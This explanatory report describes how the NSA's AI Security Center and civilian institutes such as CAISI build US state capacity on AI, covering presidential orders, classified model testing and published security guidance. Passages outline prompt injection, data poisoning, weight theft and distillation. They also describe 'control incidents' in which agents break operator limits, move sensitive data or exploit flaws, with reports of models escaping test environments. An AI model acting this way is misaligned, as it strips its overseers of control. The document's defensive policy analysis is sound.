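# AI security units in defence and intelligence agencies as a route to state capacity on AI

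## What state AI capacity is, and why security agencies are a second place to build it

State capacity on AI is a government's own ability to understand, test and act on advanced artificial intelligence. Before 2023 most governments had little of it, because the companies that built the leading systems also employed most of the people who understood them. In November 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies and that the US government was trying to catch up (CNAS, 2025).

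Governments have tried to close the gap through civilian institutes and security units. Civilian institutes are public bodies outside the intelligence and defence agencies that test or study advanced AI. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Security units are teams working on AI inside cyber, intelligence or defence agencies, such as the AI Security Center at the US National Security Agency (NSA). They do much of their work in secret, and outsiders know far less about them. Their role has nonetheless grown. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which commercial models count as having advanced cyber capabilities.

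### The five parts of capacity

Capacity consists of staff, money, computing power, access to models, and influence on decisions.

Staff means people who can run a serious test on a model and interpret the result. Governments struggle to hire them. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper from the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute, puts the top of US federal pay scales at around $250,000, a fraction of what companies pay even middling AI specialists. Money covers salaries, contractors and equipment. Computing power means the specialised chips officials need to run large models themselves. Access ranges from using the public version of a product to working with an unreleased model whose developer has switched off its safeguards. Influence means that a decision-maker acts on what the staff find.

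A government office can have a lot of one part of state capacity, such as expertise, and little of another, such as influence. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from an organisation that places technical specialists in federal offices, gives an example. CAISI had agreements with the leading developers and a record of testing models, but the June order made its parent agency only one of several bodies to consult on the new testing arrangements. The Treasury, which had hardly touched AI policy six months earlier and had little visible expertise in it, became a co-leader of those arrangements.

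CNAS instead divides the subject into situational awareness, policy agility and incident response, which are things a government should be able to do. The five parts are what it needs in order to do them, and they are easier to count.

### Models, tests and classified systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

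An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI. It consists of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. According to the company, the models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. In most cases, they also answered questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely, and their scores then mean little. Some secrecy is therefore normal in evaluation work, even when a civilian body does it.

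A signals intelligence agency gathers intelligence by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. The same skills are useful for defending a government's own networks, and several countries give one agency both jobs. Examples are the NSA and Britain's GCHQ, whose defensive and more public arm is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

A classified system is a computer or network that holds information the state has marked as secret. Only people who have been vetted and given a security clearance may use it. Commercial models normally run on their developers' own or rented servers, so officials who want to test one against secret material need a copy inside a classified system. This is one practical reason security agencies have a part in testing.

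### The civilian institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first two civilian institutes in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and called both the AI Safety Institute. Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea followed in 2024. The institutes mainly evaluate models. Staff question a model, or give it tasks, to learn whether it could help someone break into a network or make a weapon. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and has other duties as well, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists under the centre's latest name. The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards, assesses models from rival countries and looks for hidden backdoors in them, and argues abroad against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome.

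Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a company to hand over a model. They sign voluntary agreements with developers, who then provide access, sometimes before release. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, kept the system voluntary when he remade the American institute as CAISI in June 2025. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him telling an audience a few days earlier, "We're not going to regulate it." Because access is voluntary, developers have a large say in what the testers see and when. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download them. CAISI could assess GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, without any agreement.

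### The main bodies and their names

| Body | Kind | Parent | Founded | Changes of name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Civilian institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | AI Safety Institute until February 2025 |
| CAISI | Civilian institute | NIST, US Department of Commerce | November 2023 (announced) | AI Safety Institute until June 2025; CAISSI from autumn 2026 |
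| AI Security Center (AISC) | Security unit | NSA, US Department of Defense (now also "Department of War") | September 2023 (announced) | Super Intelligence Security Center from autumn 2026 |
| NCSC | Cyber agency | GCHQ, which answers to the Foreign Secretary | 2016 | None |
| Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) | Research partnership | British government with universities and industry | November 2024 | None |

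The American changes of autumn 2026 all result from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September. A week earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order's full text. It requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Older regulations, contracts and presidential orders keep their wording, so the June order on frontier models still refers to AI.

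The order changed only the name, giving "Super Intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gave to "artificial intelligence", which includes quite modest software. In research, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for legislation. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note for companies, points out that only Congress can change the statutory definition and that the order carries no penalty for using the old term.

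The agencies nevertheless changed the names quickly. At the end of September the menu on the NSA (2026) website still listed the Artificial Intelligence Security Center. By 20 October the agency was issuing guidance in the name of the Super Intelligence Security Center, jointly with the renamed civilian centre at NIST. The NSA largely replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which produced some odd phrases, such as "decades-long SI expertise" on its website. NIST rearranged the whole title, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most writing about the two centres uses the older names.

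The third new name, the Super Intelligence Force, belongs to a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. It has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026). It is not a new intelligence agency and has no enforcement powers of its own (STL.News, 2026). Still, Trump chose the head of the intelligence community to coordinate AI policy across the government.

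### The case for the security route

Supporters of building capacity in security agencies rely on four claims, and evidence could count for or against each of them.

One argument for building capacity in security agencies is that they have more money. Horizon describes the Department of War as a major player in AI policy because of its enormous research budget and buying power. On the civilian side, the America First Policy Institute argues that CAISI lacks both statutory authorisation and appropriate funding. Even if both points are right, the security agencies' AI units may not be better funded, since a rich department can have a poorly funded AI unit. The useful comparison is between the budgets of the units themselves, but the NSA does not publish one for its centre.

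The NSA itself makes the claim about secret threat knowledge in *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which gives the agency's "extensive threat insights" as a reason for placing such a centre there. The reasoning is roughly that an agency that intercepts the communications of foreign hackers and intelligence services learns what they are trying to do with AI and to AI systems. It can then test for those attacks, while a civilian tester must guess or wait for published incidents. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, leaned the same way in mid-2025, when he suggested the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible homes for work on whether AI helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Confirming the claim would require showing that a classified test found a danger that an unclassified one had missed, and any such cases are probably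 classified too. The claim also supports placing this work in the Energy Department, whose weapons laboratories have secret facilities and deep knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and whose supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings.

The evidence is better on technical staff. Horizon, which has no obvious stake in the NSA's standing, says the agency has one of the government's deepest pools of technical cyber talent, so it would not have to build a team from nothing. But testing a frontier model takes more than skill in breaking into networks. Horizon calls people who combine AI and cyber expertise extremely scarce, and the same limits on federal pay make them hard for any agency to recruit. Agencies that work on cyber security can also lose staff. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal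 networks, lost about a third of its people in the year to June 2026 and was on its third acting director.

The last claim, that security agencies survive changes of government better than civilian ones, is largely an inference from the troubles of the civilian side. The America First Policy Institute accuses the Biden administration of trying to co-opt technical centres of this kind for its own ends, and warns that later administrations may try again. The Trump administration's treatment of the American institute also suggests that civilian bodies are vulnerable to a change of government. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the institute had been bracing for changes since the inauguration and had no place at that year's Paris AI summit. (Officials dropped the name in that headline within days.) But the institute survived,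 and MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours government work on AI risk, saw its core mission continuing under a new name and credited support from both parties (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The NSA has also had upheavals. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported that its director, Gen. Joshua Rudd, had given the agency 30 days to replace its directorates with five centres, one of them for AI. Matishak's sources could not tell him what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which contains the AI Security Center. The AI Security Center was still issuing guidance after the 30 days ended, so the reorganisation had not abolished it. The NSA dates from 1952 and is very unlikely to disappear after an election, but a three-year-old unit inside it has less protection. The claim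 of durability needs to hold for the unit.

The list of claims leaves out access to models because the June order set up only a voluntary framework for sharing them with the government before release. The NSA gained the power to designate a model, but not to demand access to it.

### Two alleged costs

Critics fear that security agencies will study too narrow a range of risks. The June order partly supports this concern, since its classified benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. Horizon says the current agencies are involved because frontier models happened to transform cyber security first. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, expects biology to follow. If he is right, a system built around the NSA's strengths will have people with the wrong expertise at its centre. Many specialists, however, doubt that a comparable jump in biology is close.

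The contrast with the civilian side is weaker than this criticism suggests. CAISI's own brief is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons. That is wider than the NSA's remit, but it does not mention discrimination or lost jobs. Security agencies can also widen their interests. On 20 October, the NSA (2026) issued guidance with CAISI and others on incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that their users never intended, including during tests. A few years earlier, that subject was mostly the concern of AI safety researchers.

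The other alleged drawback is weaker accountability. In June 2026, OpenAI argued for civilian oversight of frontier models and wanted CAISI to have the job that the White House was giving to the NSA, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI is an interested party, since it would be choosing who examines its own products, but the worry does not depend on its motives. When the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, spoke publicly that August about the agency's conversations with frontier developers, he did not name the companies or the models the NSA was using, or say whether any developer had given it an unreleased system (Defense One, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge how well an agency tests models without knowing which ones it has.

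Openness on the civilian side also depends on what the White House will allow. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its frontier model test results. The centre's website listed its assessment of GLM-5.2 that autumn, so publication had not stopped entirely. But GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model, and the public would need results on American models to check the American companies.

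## The NSA's AI Security Center and what it is told to do

Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the AI Security Center on 28 September 2023, five weeks before the British and American governments announced their civilian institutes. According to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*, the idea came out of a recent study, and the centre was to bring together AI security work the agency was already doing. At first it was therefore as much a reorganisation of existing specialists as an addition to them.

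Nakasone gave the centre two main areas to cover. The first was national security systems, the networks that carry classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on, and the second was the defence industrial base, the companies that supply the armed forces. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) reported that he also wanted it to work with American industry, national laboratories, universities and foreign partners. The NSA still describes the aim in nearly the same words, as promoting the secure development, integration and adoption of AI in those two areas. So the centre has to help the military use AI as well as protect the AI it uses. Companies like OpenAI, which mostly sell to the public, were partners at most.

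The agency defines AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". An attacker can make a system learn the wrong thing by corrupting its training data, and may get it to do the wrong thing by hiding instructions in a document it reads. A system reveals the wrong thing when it gives up confidential data, or when someone copies its weights, the numbers that store what a model learned in training. According to Clark's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Nakasone's successor, Gen. Timothy Haugh, saw particular value in protecting companies' intellectual property and in making sure that people use models properly.

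### Contractors, intelligence and the "National Manager"

The centre sits inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the agency that deals with companies. According to Horizon, the Collaboration Center works with defence contractors, other industry and federal agencies to protect them from hackers working for foreign states. It also offers contractors free cyber security services. An AI unit placed there inherits these contacts and the practice of exchanging information with them.

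The NSA brings intelligence and legal authority to the Center. In April 2026 its director, Gen. Joshua Rudd, described the NSA to the Senate Armed Services Committee as a combat support agency, a part of the intelligence community and the security overseer of vital national security systems. His title in that last role is National Manager. President Trump restated the role on 12 June 2026 in the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), known as NSPM-12, which replaced a 1990 directive and a 2022 Biden memorandum.

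As National Manager, the director assesses how secure the government's classified and military networks are, passes on information about threats to them, and runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies their security. If he knows of or reasonably suspects a serious threat, he can also issue an emergency directive ordering the head of any agency to take any lawful action on such a network, including one that a contractor runs for the agency. He could presumably use this power to have a compromised commercial model on a classified network switched off.

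NSPM-12 also limits the director. Under the 2022 memorandum he could issue standing orders, called binding operational directives. Trump told the Committee on National Security Systems to decide which of these to keep and reissue them as its own, after which the director rescinds the originals. The director has one of the committee's four seats. The others belong to representatives of the Pentagon, the director of national intelligence and the White House budget office, and a member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. The NSA keeps considerable practical influence because it supplies the committee's permanent secretariat. NIST also has some influence, because its cyber security standards are the minimum for these networks unless the committee decides otherwise.

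None of this reaches an unreleased model on a developer's own servers, which are not a national security system.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

A national security memorandum is a president's written instruction to the security agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and the next president can withdraw it. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether AI models could detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The NSA was to do this through the AI Security Center, in coordination with the civilian AI Safety Institute. Biden also made the institute the government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary testing.

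The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month into Trump's second term. At least some of the capability was built. By May 2026 the centre was working with the Commerce Department to analyse new models' cyber capabilities, according to Cybersecurity Italia's *AI, il Pentagono lavora per potenziare le operazioni cyber offensive*, which relayed reporting by Politico.

Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. The replacement, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), or NSPM-11, is mainly about speed. Trump complained of "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations and wanted military and intelligence staff to have the most advanced models without delay. He also required that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable or alter an AI system those staff depend on.

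NSPM-11 drops the division of labour with the civilian side and, as Horizon points out, does not mention the Commerce Department, which contains CAISI. The NSA director's power to designate commercial models comes from the separate executive order of 2 June. NSPM-11 names the AI Security Center only once, in a clause on partnerships with industry. It assigns the other relevant tasks to the director, who can give them to any part of the agency.

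The public text may not be the whole mandate, because Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive national security issues within 90 days (by 3 September).

### Three tasks due on 3 October 2026

Three clauses of NSPM-11 bear most directly on the centre, and each carries a deadline of 120 days.

Section 4(c) concerns industry. The defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, acting through the AI Security Center, must develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure America's most advanced AI. The clause suggests what these might include:

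- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly testers attack a system to find its weaknesses;
- help with vetting staff;
- joint security research that companies could not undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors already receive.

The last item explains much of the reasoning behind the centre's location, since it would extend to AI developers a service the Collaboration Center already gives to arms suppliers. The clause also singles out malicious distillation. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes distillation as querying one AI system repeatedly to build another that mimics it. In April the White House had accused China of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is a hard problem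 for a unit used to guarding networks, because the attacker need not break into anything. The attacker can be a paying customer, whom the company has to recognise from a pattern of questions. Intelligence on who is behind the accounts would help, and the NSA may have it.

Section 5(e) requires the director of national intelligence, the defence secretary and the NSA's director to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with guidance that sets baseline security practices for the military and intelligence agencies. They must coordinate with the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury, and four White House officials then review the result before publication. In this section Trump invoked the NSA director's authority as National Manager, which could provide a way to make the strategy binding on classified networks.

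Section 5(f) requires the defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for the test, evaluation, verification and validation of AI in national security. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does the job its users need. Common methods would let one agency rely on another's results instead of repeating the work. The methods apply to systems the government itself uses, unlike the executive order's classified cyber benchmark, which measures how dangerous a commercial model is. Two White House officials review them, and they are published only "where appropriate".

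It is unclear whether the agencies met the deadline, and the memorandum makes this hard to check. Section 4(c) requires no report, and a company may not want to advertise that the NSA helps to vet its staff. The strategy and the test methods could have reached the White House on time and still be under review, or be partly secret. In August the deputy director mentioned talks with developers, but ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) linked them to the voluntary testing scheme in the executive order, so they are weak evidence of progress on security partnerships. The centre also issued joint guidance in mid-October, but NIST traced it to NIST's own incident-response recommendations and the White House's 2025 AI action plan.

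### Published advice

The centre's guidance documents are the part of its work that outsiders can judge. It issued the first, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024 with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The document is for organisations that use their own equipment or a private cloud to run an AI system somebody else built. Much of it is ordinary cyber security advice, such as checking that files are genuine before installing them, restricting who can reach the system, keeping logs and installing updates. The advice more specific to AI is to isolate model weights and guard them closely, because a thief who copies them has the model.

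*AI Data Security* followed in May 2025, with the same partners except Canada. It covers three risks in the data that organisations use to train and run AI systems: unreliable supply, malicious alteration, and drift, which happens when the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. Large training sets are often lists of web addresses, some of which expire. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can cheaply buy an expired address and put new content there, which anyone who later downloads the set will collect. The agencies recommend recording where data came from and using cryptographic checks that reveal any change.

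The centre's later publications covered AI systems that can act. In December 2025 it joined CISA, Australia's cyber agency and several other governments in publishing principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as power plants and water works. On 20 May 2026 the NSA (2026) released security design considerations for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. These connections are useful, but they let a manipulated model do more damage.

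There is little evidence that organisations follow this advice. It is not binding, although the Committee on National Security Systems could turn parts of it into rules for classified networks. The list of co-signers shows that the centre can get allied governments to agree on a text, which is useful because a company operating in several countries receives one set of recommendations. Whether any contractor changed its practice is a separate question. To measure that, the NSA would need something like a survey of contractors, or incident records showing whether firms that took the advice fared better.

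### The October 2026 guidance on incidents

CAISI, the AI Security Center and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* on 16 October 2026, and the NSA announced it four days later. It covers what the agencies call control incidents. In their full definition, reported by The Vanguard USA, AI agents break limits or security measures that the operator set, without direction from the operator or an attacker. The definition therefore excludes hijacked agents, the main subject of earlier security advice. The NSA's examples include agents that move sensitive data to places it should not go and agents that find and exploit a flaw to gain access.

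The ten practices cover an incident from preparation to reporting. Before a test, developers should give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, and have both people and AI systems try to defeat the controls. They should begin or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. During a test, they should watch for agents outside the intended boundaries and have a shutdown policy ready, including for when the monitoring fails. Afterwards, they should preserve what investigators will need and confirm that the safeguards work before restarting anything.

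Organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, are a new audience for the NSA. Few besides frontier developers and their testers do this work. Members of a NIST consortium commented on the text, so some of its likely users contributed to it. The advice came after a summer in which several developers said their models had escaped test environments. CyberScoop, a trade publication, called it the federal government's most detailed advice on securing such environments.

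The guidance could add to the government's own capacity through incident reporting. The agencies ask developers to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with both CAISI and the AI Security Center, and to tell the public where appropriate. If developers do so, the two centres will learn about failures that no outside test would reveal. But developers have little reason to comply beyond goodwill and the wish to avoid stricter rules. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

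### Commercial models on top-secret networks

In spring 2026 Rudd told staff in an internal email that he was setting up a task force across the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations command, which he also leads. Politico revealed the task force in May. According to The Decoder's summary of the Politico report, *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, the group is to work out how to run models from companies such as OpenAI and Google safely on "high-side" systems, the networks with the highest classification. The AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, and a Cyber Command officer is in charge.

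The immediate cause was Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had released in April to a restricted group because of its ability to find security flaws. Lt. Gen. Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI tools were becoming essential to attack and defence.

Moving a commercial model onto a top-secret network is awkward because the network has no ordinary connection to the internet, so the model and every later update must cross a controlled boundary. As National Manager, the NSA already sets the requirements for such crossings and tests the products that make them. Classified information is also divided into compartments, and a model that has read material from one could reveal it to a user cleared only for another. The AI Security Center studies how AI systems leak information, so it is an obvious source of help, but here it is advising a customer in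 a hurry. Its founding brief covers both security and adoption, which allows it to take on this role, although the two aims will sometimes conflict.

Choosing suppliers is a separate problem. Sabin (2026) reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* that Cyber Command's chief AI officer said in April that the command meant to test and deploy the strongest models regardless of politics or even country of origin. The Pentagon had meanwhile labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Yet Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, to help staff use Mythos, according to a Financial Times report relayed in TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*.

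Later in June, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). NSPM-11 had been in force for less than three weeks. Trump had written it partly to stop companies from withdrawing AI that the military relied on, but in this case the White House imposed the limits.

### The new AI mission centre

The Washington Post first reported on 13 September 2026 that Rudd was restructuring the whole agency. Matishak confirmed the plan the same day from his own sources. The five new mission centres cover AI, China, cyber security, combat support and global intelligence, and each has its own chief. Rudd wants to get intelligence to military users faster. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the changes were due to begin in October, which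 put them in the same weeks as the deadlines in NSPM-11.

The AI mission centre is one of the agency's five main divisions. The AI Security Center, despite its similar name, is a separate, smaller defensive unit two levels down. Rudd could put it in the AI mission centre, alongside the people who use AI to collect and analyse intelligence, or keep it with the defenders in the cyber security mission centre. Moving it would give it closer contact with the agency's strongest AI users, and perhaps more computing power, but would also put the people who warn about weaknesses in AI under a chief whose success depends on using more of it. Keeping it where it is would protect its ties to contractors, provided that the Collaboration Center survives.

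In October the NSA's website still listed the renamed AI Security Center as part of the Collaboration Center. The agency may have decided to keep it there, or it may have updated only the name on the page.

Earlier reorganisations give some reason for caution about the new plan. Current and former officials told Matishak that the last one on this scale, about a decade ago, failed and added confusion. The NSA abandoned another that began around the start of Trump's second term. Rudd and Kosiba expect the new plan to "break things" and intend to adjust as they go. A former official expected all five mission centres to be fully operational by January 2027.

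## Classified testing of commercial AI models

The NSA's power to judge commercial models comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, of 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability (a set of scored tasks for comparing models) and to set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could submit models before release.

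The process has six steps:

1. The three agencies build the benchmark, consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of NIST.
2. They settle the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model.
3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
4. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Pentagon.
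5. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
6. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early.

Much of the design is meant to give trusted partners early access to models that are good at finding security flaws. If power companies and banks can use such a model for a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair the flaws it finds before attackers have the same tool. Trump also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate.

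The drafting leaves some doubt about what the director decides. The agencies are to "determine the threshold", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. That phrase could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both. The 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before its public release.

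Trump explicitly ruled out a mandatory licence, permit or preclearance (official approval before release) for any new AI model. The director can designate a model as dangerous but cannot block its release, so the developer could lawfully release it the next day. Developers face no penalty for declining to take part in the testing. The order also gives no one a right to sue, so a developer that thinks the director is wrong cannot use it to challenge him in court.

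Industry fought mainly over the time limit. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump called off the signing of that draft because he feared it would slow innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the limit was cut to 30 days, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The signed version also added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, to the list of people to consult.

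### The unpublished framework

OpenAI said within days that it would take part (Dent 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 3 August, two days after the deadline, the White House announced that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The benchmark and the thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is not (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so the largest developers know terms that have not been disclosed to smaller competitors or the public.

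The White House told developers in August that the programme would leave out open-weight models. People familiar with the plan told Politico that it would cover only top-tier products from American developers, as Semafor noted. Leaving out open-weight models makes some sense, since the NSA can download them like anyone else. But the order was meant to give defenders a head start, and they get none with these models, because attackers can download them on the day of release and developers cannot recall them.

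On 27 August Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not explain what access meant. Defense One pointed out that the NSA might use a model through the company's own service, run a copy on government computers, or get access to test the security of classified networks. None of these requires the June process. Kosiba was also speaking partly as a customer, because the NSA uses these models itself, and he did not establish that the testing scheme was running.

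The first public evidence of a review came a week later, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, and that the process was "productive". Submission was voluntary, but "we of course did it," he said, as reported in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI had given Astra its highest cyber risk rating, which made the model a natural candidate. Altman's remarks indicate that some kind of review took place, but he did not say how long the government had the model, what it tested, or whether the NSA's director designated it. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

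The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported on 3 September that federal agencies were being sued over the framework, amid allegations that it could hide manipulation and corruption. The advocacy group Protect Democracy was among the critics. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House asking for the document, arguing that the public should know how the government interprets the law.

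A Semafor columnist thought the critics were mistaken. He agreed that secret tests for drugs or cars would inspire no confidence, but argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is little to conceal. He thought the scheme mainly gives the government early notice of what is coming, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a fair defence of classifying the tasks, but it does not explain why the White House withheld an unclassified document that three companies had already read.

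The June order was on the agenda when Trump's Super Intelligence Force met on 12 November. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language summary of a Bloomberg story, reported that the commerce secretary, the national cyber director and the science adviser discussed pre-release testing at the meeting, but it mentioned no decision. Participation was still voluntary, and as of early December the government had not named any covered frontier models.

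### What secret knowledge adds: the nuclear case

The strongest example of classified knowledge improving a test comes from nuclear weapons. American law treats much of the information about weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. A company can therefore question its model to test whether it can help build a bomb, but the company has nobody who is allowed to both know the right answers and tell it whether the model gave them.

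In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Anthropic's Claude models for nuclear risks on a system cleared for top-secret information. Its specialists questioned the models as an adversary would, and could recognise a dangerous answer. Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has published its findings about the models.

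They did publish figures for a safeguard that came out of the work. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads conversations with Claude and separates worrying nuclear questions from harmless ones about power stations, medicine or arms control. The NNSA could not share weapon secrets, so its experts wrote a list of warning signs for Anthropic's staff to use. Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on a few hundred invented ones.

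The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. Those are good results for a first version, but the test was small. Even with no false alarms in 300 harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Claude handles so many conversations that a rate far below 1% would produce many more false alarms than real cases. Anthropic saw a mild form of this problem when it began using the classifier on real traffic and news from the Middle East set off false alarms. A second system that reads flagged conversations together identified those conversations as harmless.

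The 96% figure measures the filter's performance, not how much Claude knew about weapons or how much a determined person could get out of it. No figures for either are public. The work does show that a security agency can turn secret knowledge into something a company can use without revealing the secret.

Testing a model's hacking ability requires less secrecy than testing its ability to design weapons, which matters for the June order. Nearly all the knowledge a hacker needs is public, and a tester without clearance can usually see whether the model got into the target computer. Secrecy could still help. The NSA may know of unpublished software flaws to use as test cases, it knows how foreign hackers work, and it can build copies of classified networks. Keeping the tasks secret also prevents developers from training on them, but this does not require classification. Scale AI kept its chemistry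 questions private without it. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that evaluates models on "sequestered" data, which developers cannot see, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Cyber tests without classified benchmarks

The two civilian institutes had been testing models' hacking ability for some time before the NSA received its new role. Their basic method is the capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise from hacking competitions. The testers hide a short string of text on a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it finds the string. Scoring needs no judgement, and the testers can rate each challenge by the skill a person would need to solve it.

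In late 2024 CAISI and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before release. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best earlier model. OpenAI's o1 solved 45%. The same Claude model solved 36% of the British institute's own apprentice-level challenges, against 29% for the best earlier model. These models were not much help to a skilled attacker, but the exercises showed that two public bodies could get unreleased models, test them within weeks, and publish the results.

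UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024.

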